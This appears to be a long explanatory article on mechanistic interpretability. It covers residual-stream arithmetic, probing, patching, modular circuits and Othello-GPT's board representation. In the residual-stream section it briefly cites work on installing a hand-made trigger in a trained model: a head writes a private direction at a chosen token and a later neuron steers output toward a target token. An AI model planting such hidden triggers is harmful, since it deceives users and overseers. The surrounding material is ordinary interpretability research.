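# Modularity in trained networks: finding intermediate features that one part of a model computes and another part uses

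## How the parts of a trained network pass information to each other

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training repeatedly corrects using examples. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows to get from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps from the weights and activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output).

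Researchers ask whether a trained network's computation can be divided into separate steps. An early part of the network might compute an intermediate value, and a later part might use only that value. A researcher could then study each part on its own, much as a programmer can read a function without reading the code that calls it. If the steps cannot be separated, an explanation has to cover the whole computation at once.

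*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Any modules in a trained network therefore have to be found, rather than assumed to match the parts that engineers built into it.

### The transformer and its running sum

Most large language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the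 vector's entries and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. After the last layer, a linear map converts each vector into a score for every possible next token.

No component overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any one position, its content after L layers is a plain sum:

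x_L = x_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_L + m_L

Here x_0 is the token's starting vector, a_k is what the attention heads of layer k add, and m_k is what the MLP of layer k adds. The heads within a layer work independently, so a_k is a sum with one term per head.

Components take their input from the stream through linear maps. In the simplest case a component has a weight vector r and receives the dot product r·x_L. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so this input splits into one number for each earlier component:

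r·x_L = r·x_0 + r·a_1 + r·m_1 + … + r·a_L + r·m_L

Suppose a head in layer 2 adds 3 units along a unit vector d, nothing else in the residual stream has a component along d, and a neuron in layer 9 has the weight vector r = 2d. The neuron receives 2 × 3 = 6 from that head, whatever the layers in between add along other directions. The head is a writer of this value and the neuron is a reader of it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes how to install such a pair by hand in a trained model, with the original model supplying only the stream between them. An attention head writes a private direction wherever a chosen token occurs, and an MLP neuron in a later layer reads that direction and pushes the output towards a target token.

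This arithmetic has limits. Transformers rescale the vector before each read, which for a single fixed input amounts roughly to multiplying everything by a constant. The more serious limit is that the sum describes a finished run and does not predict an altered one. As *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, a change to one term alters the input of every later component, and because those components are nonlinear, their own terms change in ways that no simple formula gives. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) turns this dependence into a quantity. If g_i(x) is what layer i adds when it receives x, then

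δ_ij(x) = g_j(x + g_i(x)) − g_j(x)

is the part of layer j's output that exists only because layer i wrote first. Where δ_ij is zero, the two layers merely sit one after the other. Where it is not, information has passed between them.

### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in activation space. In that case, the dot product of the activations with that direction measures how strongly the property is present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction in the residual stream that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request.

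A model may need more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues count about 100 MLP neurons in the first half of a 50-layer transformer for every dimension of its residual stream. Superposition is the hypothesis that models fit the extra features in by letting feature directions overlap. In a plane, for instance, three directions at 120 degrees to each other can hold three features, but one unit of any feature then registers as −0.5 on each of the other two. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, since neurons that respond to unrelated things can arise without it.

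*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) demonstrates the main experimental tools on small arithmetic models. Darade and Thorat trained 10-layer transformers to take a number N, a base B and a position D, and return the digit at position D when N is written in base B. For example, if N is 255, B is 16 and D is 0, the answer is 15. The models answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly. The textbook method for finding the digit is to divide N by B^D, round down, and take the remainder after division by B.

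A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. At the token that gives D, a linear probe recovered the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what depends on it. When Darade and Thorat blocked the attention from the answer positions to the D token in every layer, accuracy fell to 32.06%.

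Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, copies an activation from a run on one input (the donor) into a run on another. When the answer positions received what a donor with a different D would have sent them, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. Donors that differed only in N or only in B changed nothing, although the quotient that the probe had found at that token depends on all three numbers. Evidently, a value can be present in the activations without being passed on by the expected route.

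A circuit is a small set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines it as a sparse subgraph of the network's full wiring diagram. In the digit models, a circuit with about 20% of the candidate attention connections still answered 93.40% of questions correctly.

### What counts as an interface

A network f can be cut at any layer, so that its output on the whole input x is f(x) = g(h(x)). Here h is everything before the cut, h(x) is the set of activations at the cut, and g is everything after it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that in a transformer the cut has to include the residual streams at all token positions. A cut that included only one position would miss information passing through the others.

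Every layered network has a cut at every layer, even if its weights are random, so the existence of a cut shows nothing about how the network is organised. h(x) may just be the whole input in another form. An interface is a much smaller summary z of h(x), such as a number, a category or the state of a game board, that passes three tests.

1. The readout test: a simple function recovers z from h(x). The researcher has to fix what "simple" means beforehand (linear, for example), because a powerful enough readout could compute z by itself from any activations that preserve the input.
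2. The intervention test: if the researcher changes z in the activations and leaves the rest alone, the output changes as a stated rule for the later computation predicts.
3. The bypass test: for the behaviour in question, the rest of the input matters only through z. If the researcher keeps z and replaces everything else in h(x) with activations from another input, the behaviour stays the same.

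An intermediate feature z divides a computation into a front part, made up of the components that compute z, and a back part, made up of the components that use it. The two parts can differ in size and need not meet at a single layer. A well-known candidate for z is the board state in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on transcripts of Othello games.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) gave the intervention test its standard form in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes the sum of the first two at some internal location before adding the third. The network outputs 6 when run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, replacing the contents of that location during this run with its contents from a run on (4, 5, 6) must change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The output must match the hypothesis's prediction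 for every such pair of inputs.

The bypass test corresponds to what Li and colleagues call causal completeness, which requires that the output can be computed from z alone. They doubt that anyone will find a complete summary inside a system like ChatGPT, so they define a weaker version for a single aspect of the output. In their example, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had one neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron at zero produced negative text and fixing it at one produced positive text, but the neuron does not determine the next character. The test therefore has to be specified for a particular behaviour, since this neuron could be an interface for tone but not for spelling.

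Some architectures pass the bypass test by construction. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) analyses models whose predictor receives only a summary of the past and the current action. Two histories with the same summary therefore lead to the same prediction for a given action, so if the predictions are all correct, the summary must contain everything in the history that is relevant to them. An ordinary transformer may fail the test, because the starting vector and every other component's output remain in the residual stream alongside z. Later components can use them, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

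### A network that adds and then compares

Take two digits a and b, each from 0 to 9, and let the correct answer be "yes" when their sum is at least 10. Each digit enters the network as ten on/off inputs, one for each value it might have. The first layer has two neurons, with weights that make their activations

h_1 = 2a + b and h_2 = a + 2b

The second layer outputs "yes" when h_1 + h_2 exceeds 28.5. Since h_1 + h_2 = 3(a + b), this is equivalent to a + b exceeding 9.5. The candidate interface is z = a + b.

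For the input (3, 4), the two neurons hold 10 and 11. Neither value is the sum, and the first neuron alone doesn't determine it, since it also holds 10 for the input (5, 0). But adding the two values and dividing by 3 gives 7, and the same calculation gives the sum for all hundred inputs, so z passes the readout test. This is weak evidence, because the sum is already a linear function of the inputs and a linear probe would find it there too. Li and colleagues count a value as learned only when the same kind of readout fails on the raw input, and here it succeeds. The case for z therefore depends on the other two tests.

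The intervention test uses (9, 2) as the donor, whose neurons hold 20 and 13 and whose sum is 11. To put 11 into the run on (3, 4) without changing anything else, we raise h_1 + h_2 from 21 to 33 and keep h_1 − h_2 at −1. The neurons now hold 16 and 17. Their total exceeds 28.5, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes", as the rule "yes if z is at least 10" predicts. The threshold also matches the rule, since setting z to 9 gives a total of 27 and a "no", and setting it to 10 gives 30 and a "yes".

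The bypass test reverses the swap: it keeps z at 7 and takes everything else from the donor. The state has only two numbers, so all that remains besides their sum is their difference, which is 7 for the donor. The neurons then hold 14 and 7. Their total is still 21 and the answer is still "no", although the donor's own answer is "yes", so the sum passes this test as well as the other two.

Now consider a rival with nine neurons in its first layer, numbered 1 to 9. Neuron k computes

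ReLU([a = k] + [b ≥ 10 − k] − 1)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Neuron 3, for example, is on only when the first digit is 3 and the second is at least 7. The output is "yes" when any neuron is on. This network gives the same answer as the first for every one of the hundred inputs, but it works from a list of nine rules and never forms the sum. The inputs (0, 0) and (4, 5) both leave all nine neurons off, and the inputs (5, 5) and (5, 9) both switch on neuron 5 alone. Because the hidden states are identical while the sums differ, no probe of any power could recover the sum, and an experimenter who wanted to change it would have nowhere to write the new value.

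One test is not enough, because a probe can read a value that the network never uses. For example, the rival network could have a tenth neuron that computes a + b but whose outgoing connection has a weight of zero. A probe would read the sum perfectly, but changing that neuron's value would not affect the output. Geiger and colleagues give explicit weights for a network of this sort.

The network could also run both methods, answering "yes" if h_1 + h_2 exceeds 28.5 or if any of the nine rule neurons is on. Raising the sum from 7 to 11 in the run on (3, 4) flips the answer, so an experimenter who tried only that change would conclude that the sum controls the output. But lowering it from 11 to 7 in the run on (9, 2) has no effect, because rule neuron 9 is still on. The sum is readable and affects the output, but it is not an interface, because the input also reaches the output through the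 rule neurons.

In trained networks, too, different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, adds three numbers. The model might add any two first and then the third, or all three at once, and correct answers are consistent with each possibility. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. Networks of comparable accuracy used one, two, or at least three attention heads for the same task.

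Examining a network's internals rules out some candidate algorithms for what it computes, but more than one may still fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They used exhaustive patching to test two candidate algorithms against the network, and both matched perfectly, each at more than one place in it.

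## The case that models contain interfaces, and why circuit studies ran from input to output

In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda observed that nearly all the circuits found so far in transformers were what Nanda called end-to-end circuits, which run the whole way from input tokens to output. The best-known examples each explain one narrow behaviour. Induction heads continue a repeated passage, so after "A B" and a later "A" the model predicts "B". The circuit for indirect object identification completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another supplies the next argument name in a docstring, the description written inside a Python function. A fourth, in a one-layer transformer, adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed third number.

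Nanda also proposed looking for modular circuits, which start or end at an intermediate value inside the model. One circuit computes the value and a separate circuit uses it. In the small network that adds two digits and compares the sum with 10, the weights that form the sum would be one modular circuit and the threshold would be another.

Earlier results with probes and interpretable neurons seemed to imply that language models contain such values, though Nanda acknowledged that nothing guarantees it. On the podcast AXRP, he described a model as working in three stages. Neurons near the input turn raw tokens into something more useful, for example by treating the two tokens that make up "nappies" as one word. The middle of the model does most of the processing, and neurons near the output turn the result back into tokens.

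### Why researchers worked from the two ends

People can understand input tokens and next-token scores directly, but not a vector of a thousand numbers from halfway through the model. If a circuit ended at that vector, the researcher could not yet say what its output represented.

The experimental methods also led researchers to study circuits from input to output. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), researchers found the early circuits by ablating or patching components and tracing the effects back from the output. Patching needs a result to measure, usually the change in the model's prediction. ACDC, a widely used algorithm that automates the search, tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces what each connection carries with its value from a corrupted input, and discards the connection if the predicted probabilities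 barely change. To end a circuit partway through the model, a researcher would need something to measure there, and so would already have to know which value the model holds and where.

Nanda compares interpreting a trained network to recovering source code from a compiled program. In this analogy, an end-to-end study is like treating the program as one block and working out which lines can be ignored for a given task. Programmers reading unfamiliar code usually start by looking for the variables instead.

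### The image-model precedent

Work on image models had started with the neurons. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) compares a network to a program full of unexplained assignments, and its neurons to variables with names such as is_curve, is_wheel and is_car. It proposes understanding the neurons first, then the weights that connect them.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced how features are built from earlier ones in parts of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One early layer has a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron preferring a different orientation. The main inputs to these curve detectors are simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights links an early detector to a later one, and where the two prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in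 the grid lie along a curve. In the next layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take the curve detectors as input. In a later layer, a car detector combines wheels in the lower part of the area it covers with car windows in the upper part.

None of this required looking at the network's final answer. *Zoom In* tests the interpretation of the curve neurons by checking whether their inputs could be used to detect curves and whether the neurons that use their outputs compute something for which curves are relevant. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lists, for each neuron, the 50 neurons in the previous layer and the 50 in the next to which it connects most strongly. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers went further and set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. The resulting curve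 neurons responded much like those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations. This tested the modular circuit directly, because the researchers were trying to reproduce the activity of neurons in the middle of the network.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises two objections to the car example. First, explaining the car neuron by wheels, windows and car bodies doesn't explain how the network detects wheels, so it moves the question back one layer. Second, the explanation ignores every other connection into the car neuron, without measuring how much of the neuron's behaviour remains without them. The first objection isn't serious, because a modular explanation is supposed to move the question back, provided that someone answers it separately. The second is serious, because if the neglected connections matter, the circuit describes a somewhat different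 neuron, and the error passes to everything that uses it. Olah and colleagues acknowledge a long tail of smaller connections into the curve detectors.

The approach was harder to carry over to transformers because it depended on neurons whose meaning one could name. Even InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The same problem arises one layer after the car detector they studied, where the network spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

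### What modular circuits would save

Nanda expected modular circuits to be shallower, because they cover only part of the route from input to output. In the best case, a researcher could analyse a single head or neuron in isolation. Nanda also expected these circuits to be composable, so that someone who knows what one circuit computes could study the circuits that use its result without knowing how the first one works.

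Composability matters more as the number of paths from input to output grows. Suppose a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is plural. It might work this out in 3 ways: from the noun's ending, from a number word such as "three", or from two names joined by "and". It might use the result to make 4 choices: "are" over "is", "have" over "has", "they" over "it", and "themselves" over "itself". That makes 3 × 4 = 12 paths to study from end to end. If all of them pass through one shared value, there are 3 + 4 = 7 modular circuits to explain instead. With 10 ways to compute the value and 20 uses for it, there would be 30 modular circuits instead of 200 paths.

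The saving requires every reader to respond to the value in the same way, whichever route supplied it. Suppose the circuit that chooses "themselves" also responds directly to the word "and". Its behaviour then depends on which of the 3 routes supplied the value, so it has to be studied separately with each one. The total is then 9 studies: 3 of the writers, 3 of the other readers, and 3 of the end-to-end paths through this circuit. A few more readers like this one would eliminate the saving.

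Nanda also hoped that modular circuits would help predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where known parts might combine in new ways. An end-to-end circuit found on one kind of prompt is of little use for such predictions.

### Two routes to an interface

To split a computation, a researcher has to know exactly what the first circuit passes to the second. Nanda saw two ways to find this out.

One approach is to start from units that the architecture already provides. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so single neurons have a special status that arbitrary directions in the residual stream lack. Attention patterns, the weights a head gives to each earlier token, are also easy to inspect because they refer to particular tokens. Where such a unit has one clear meaning, it's a ready-made place to divide the model. Nanda doubted that there would be enough units with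 one clear meaning, because of superposition, although some researchers in 2026 take a more favourable view of neurons. Attention patterns also show only where a head reads from, not what it copies, and the docstring study found a head that did different jobs in different contexts.

The other approach is to train a linear probe and treat its direction as the interface. This can work under superposition, since the direction doesn't have to line up with any neuron. It also makes candidate writers and readers fairly easy to find. The probe's output splits into one contribution from each earlier head and MLP, which gives the candidate writers. Comparing the probe direction with the input weights of later components gives the candidate readers. Patching can then measure its effect in the middle of the model, as the change in the probe's output.

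The difficulty is that a probe may predict the value well and still point in the wrong direction. Let d be the unit direction that the model really uses, and let the probe's direction be

p = 0.7d + 0.71e

where e is a unit direction at right angles to d. The cosine similarity between p and d is 0.7, which Nanda thought might be quite good enough for a working probe. If the feature along e usually accompanies the value in the training data, the probe's accuracy will hardly suffer. But a head that writes one unit along e adds 0.71 to the reading, while a head that writes one unit along d adds only 0.70. The analysis would rank the irrelevant head above the one that computes the value.

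Overlap between two directions is hard to interpret because it may be interference from superposition, or it may be useful for one feature to contribute to another. Nanda suggested several remedies, including choosing the direction that works best in interventions and correcting the probe using the heads and neurons that write the value. The first place to try this was Othello-GPT, where a linear probe had already located the board state in the residual stream.

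### The argument from data formats

Nanda's case rests on what researchers would gain if interfaces exist. Thane Ruthenis, in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, gives a reason to expect them. The argument starts with two parties who need each other, a customer who can supply materials and an artist who can make any of a large set of sculptures. For the arrangement to work, the customer's message has to specify one sculpture, and the artist has to interpret the message the same way every time.

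The two can number the sculptures if the catalogue is small, but this becomes impractical when it is large. If a sculpture has five figures, each with one of 10 expressions and one of 10 heights, there are 100^5, or ten billion, possible sculptures. A ten-field message that gives each figure's expression and height can specify any of them using two short tables. Ruthenis concludes that parties who exchange complex requests will settle on messages with a consistent structure, in effect a data format. Specialised modules inside a trained network would have to do the same.

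Ruthenis claims that decoding such a format has two benefits. It saves effort, because decoding the format once makes every message on that channel readable, much as learning a programming language lets someone read every program written in it. It also makes the model easier to edit. Changing a model's weights to alter one behaviour often has side effects elsewhere, whereas changing a message on a channel that exists for communication should have predictable effects.

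The argument is weaker than it looks because a network's parts, unlike the customer and the artist, are not separate from the start. Training adjusts writer and reader together, so the reader's weights can adapt to whatever awkward code the writer produces. That code will be stable, since the weights stop changing when training ends, but it need not be simple, and other readers need not share it. Ruthenis concedes something close to this for one case, expecting different learned heuristics to each connect to the model's knowledge of the world in their own way. A commenter on the essay argued that modules have a reason to share a code, since when two already communicate, it is probably easier for a third to learn the existing code than to establish a new one.

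Another commenter, who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, MySQL's storage engine, rejected the premise that working systems have modules. One InnoDB function runs to more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. Almost every query that reads from the database calls it, and after twenty years of optimisation the result works but has no clear internal boundaries. The commenter expected neural networks to develop the same way, because an optimiser takes the easiest improvement available, which is often to reuse an existing variable. A neuron will use any other neuron that carries useful information unless the architecture prevents the connection. A transformer's architecture prevents very few such connections, because every later component reads from the same residual stream.

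A reply in the same thread disputed the example on three grounds. The function is a small part of the codebase, so the codebase may still be modular. The function's programmers had used comments to divide it into five phases, which suggests five parts with different jobs. Its conditions combine perhaps four to eight terms each, whereas a truly tangled function would use a large share of its hundreds of variables in each one.

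The point about the codebase is fair, but the other two don't establish that there is an interface. Comments that mark five phases show little about how much information passes from one phase to the next, and with hundreds of variables in scope it could be a great deal. Similarly, a hundred sparse conditions that each read 4 out of 200 variables could together read all 200, and then no small summary could replace the whole state. According to the reply, nobody yet has a good definition of a natural submodule, and the two sides may mean different things by modularity. *Research agenda formalizing abstractions of computations* (February 2023) names the search for submodules as the clearest example of a useful but neglected way to simplify networks.

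### How stable is an end-to-end circuit?

One argument for modular circuits would be that end-to-end circuits are poor objects of study because they change with the prompts used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were.

In their copying task, the model receives five random tokens, a target token, ten distracting tokens and then the first five again, and it has to produce the target. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that sampled tokens at their natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

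In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the connections found in either. Two circuits from the same band shared only 38%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with freshly drawn tokens. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The researchers then tested whether the differences had any effect. They took the connections common to all five conditions, added those that ACDC had found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy improved in that condition and in the other four. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly in the condition where ACDC found them.

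| Model size | Connections common to all five conditions | Accuracy gain in own condition | Mean gain in other conditions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 74% | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| 160M | 51% | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| 410M | 36% | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| 1B | 39% | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 27% | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

The connections specific to one condition helped almost as much in the other conditions. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three runs for their condition. In the four larger models, adding the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing with the common connections alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization and attribute it mainly to redundancy. When several routes would work, a pruning algorithm has to keep one, and small differences in the inputs determine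 which.

Whole circuits were less interchangeable than one would expect from the table. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute the gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of what was in the others. Results from a second task partly support this explanation. When the models had to choose between "is" and "are", rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The band-specific connections still transferred at 94–99%.

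In a further experiment, the researchers used the full models and replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a run on another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor run's target at least 94% of the time. The swap worked best late in the network, at layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the vector may hold little besides the answer. The result shows that the model represents its answer in the same way for rare and common words, but leaves open whether any earlier intermediate value has a shared format.

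How complete a circuit appears also depends on whether it is tested at the level of connections or whole components. A strict test keeps only the selected connections and corrupts the rest. A more common, more lenient test keeps a component's entire output if the circuit includes at least one of its connections, which can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. For the connections common to all conditions, accuracy was higher under the lenient test than under the strict one, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

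To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue token meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Six of the models learned both rules and, according to separate ablations, used different components for each. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated runs on one rule. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

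Modular circuits don't automatically avoid this problem. To count 7 circuits instead of 12, a researcher must be able to distinguish three ways of computing a value from three versions of the same computation produced by a pruning algorithm. The transfer test can help with this, but Bayat Makou and colleagues applied it to connections between whole heads and MLPs, and kept or discarded each connection for all token positions at once. They could have missed specialisation among the features inside a component or between token positions.

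## Othello-GPT: a board computed in the early layers and read in the later ones

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that takes the moves played so far in a game of Othello and predicts which moves are legal next. Its training data contained only lists of moves, but researchers have read the board from its residual stream. When they edited the board there, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Othello-GPT is the best-studied case of a transformer that splits roughly into early layers that compute a feature, here the board, and later layers that use it.

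### The game and the model

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns to place a disc on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides the rules for a legal move into three. The square must be empty. The new disc must enclose an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. And it must be the player's turn, which passes to the opponent after every move unless the opponent has no legal reply. After the move, the enclosed discs change colour. A filled square stays filled, but its disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move several squares away.

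Legal moves depend only on the current board and whose turn it is, so a program could compute the board from the past moves and then the legal moves from the board. A programmer would write the first step as a loop that updates the board after each move, but an eight-layer transformer cannot run a loop of up to 59 updates. It has to compute the board after every move in parallel, within a few layers. Training could have produced a collection of shortcuts from past moves to next moves instead of this two-step solution.

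In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers with eight attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 dimensions, 2,048 neurons in each MLP and about 25 million parameters. Its 60 move tokens each stand for a square that starts empty. The vectors for these tokens were initialised at random, so they held no information about which squares were neighbours. Because the training games followed no strategy, the best possible prediction gave every legal move equal probability.

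On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. But the top prediction is a lenient measure. Cao and colleagues added up the probability the model gives to all illegal moves and found that this total rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

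### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream at the latest move. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates that never fell below 20%. This was barely better than the error rate of about 23.5% expected from a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others, since 47% of squares were occupied.

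A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer did much better, with an error rate of 11.3% after the model's first layer and 1.7% after the seventh. When the same kind of probe was trained on an untrained network, its error rate stayed at about 26%, which is evidence that the probe was not working out the board from the moves by itself.

The next step was to change the board inside the model. A nonlinear probe supplies no single direction to push along, so Li and colleagues used gradient descent on the activations:

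x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the residual stream at the latest move, α is the step size, and L measures how far the probe's output is from a target board that differs from the real one in a single square. Repeating the step moves x until the probe outputs the target board. Making this edit at each of the last five layers in turn worked best. After an edit at only one layer, later layers could still take in information about the old board.

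The researchers scored each edit by taking the model's N highest-scoring moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the target board, and counting the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 test positions, the unedited model averaged 2.68 errors against the target board and the edited model averaged 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have led to the target board, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger because the later layers applied the ordinary rules to boards that could not have appeared in training.

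The edits also gave a first indication of which layers read the board. When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probe's output matched the new board, but the predicted moves still matched the old one. They attribute this to too few layers remaining to compute new moves. Starting the edits too early also worked less well, because the shallow layers did not yet hold a reliable board.

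In a further experiment they changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the top move fell. The squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. When a move enclosed two of the opponent's discs in a line, for example, only the disc nearer the move affected the model's prediction. This matches the rules, because the move would enclose nothing along that line if the nearer disc belonged to the player, but would still enclose the nearer disc and remain legal if the farther one did. Similarly, when a move enclosed discs along two lines, changing a disc so that one line no longer counted did not rule the move out.

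### Mine, yours and empty

It was strange that later layers could use a board that linear probes could not find, because transformer components take their input from the residual stream through linear maps. In early 2023, Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, traced the problem to the labels used to train the probes. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white.

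If the model represents each disc relative to the player about to move, a linear probe can't reliably tell black discs from white ones. Let c be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when c × t is +1, so a black disc that stays where it is gives c = +1 on one move and c = −1 on the next. Giving the probe t as well doesn't help, because no weighted sum of c and t has the same sign as their product in all four cases. Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probe had found both values and combined them.

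In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". Accuracy was 90.9% at the earliest layer, 99% at layer 4 (numbering from 0 to 7) and 99.6% at layer 6. With black and white labels, it never exceeded 75%. Some of the 99% is easy to achieve, since even a board on which discs never change colour gets many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses such a board as one of its baselines.

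The relative labels also make the board easier for later layers to use. Swapping the colour of every disc turns a legal move for black into a legal move for white, so a component that uses "mine" and "yours" can apply the same rule for both players. If the discs were labelled black and white, each component would need two versions of its rule and some way of telling whose turn it was.

With a linear probe, editing the board becomes a matter of adding a vector:

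x′ = x + αp_d

where p_d is the probe's direction for the new state of the square and α sets the strength. Nanda and colleagues added it at every layer. Using the same scoring method as before, they found an average of 2.723 errors without an edit, 0.12 with the gradient method and 0.10 with the added vector. A single addition per layer therefore did as well as repeated optimisation against a nonlinear probe, which leaves much less room for the suspicion that a powerful editing method had forced the result.

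Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg repeated the edits in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) and obtained nearly zero errors, even when they changed several squares at once. They tried many combinations of edit strengths for each position, which makes a successful edit easier to find.

Their main result concerns the format of the board. A linear probe has 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each state of each square, and treats them as unrelated. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that has to build them from shared parts. It computes a matrix B from the residual stream by a linear map and scores state c on square s as

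r_s · B f_c

where r_s is a vector for the square and f_c a vector for the state. The same three state vectors serve all 64 squares. Two dimensions for the states and 52 for the squares were enough for 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters where the ordinary probe has 98,304. This resembles the message with fixed fields in Ruthenis's argument about data formats, since one code for "mine" works everywhere on the board. Whether later layers exploit the shared code is another matter. Edits through the new probe and edits along the ordinary directions both worked, so they don't separate the two possibilities.

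The board representation is a wide interface between the early and later layers. Nanda estimated that two directions per square would take up 128 of the 512 dimensions, and considered this a major use of the model's capacity. It is worthwhile because predicting legal moves is the model's only task. Nanda thought a language model would use that much capacity only where it greatly improved prediction, and would often rely on shortcuts that need less.

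### From the probe back to the writers

Nanda described the probe as a checkpoint in the middle of the model. Researchers can trace back from it to the components that compute the board and forward to the ones that use it. To trace back, they split the probe's reading for a square into the contributions of the earlier attention heads and MLPs.

Emptiness is the simplest case. Apart from the four central squares, a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there, so attention heads can establish it by looking at the earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this in the weights. When a first-layer head attends to a move m, it adds the vector

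E_m V O

to the residual stream, scaled by the amount of attention. E_m is the starting vector of the move's token, and V and O are the head's own weight matrices. If the head is recording that someone has played on the square, this vector should point away from the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. Taking the best-matching head for each square, the average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would be exactly opposite.

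The activations are also evidence that the first layer's attention heads compute which squares are filled. The probe could tell empty squares from filled ones 76.8% of the time just before these heads and 98.9% of the time just after them. This computation is a modular circuit that runs from the input tokens to a named direction in the residual stream.

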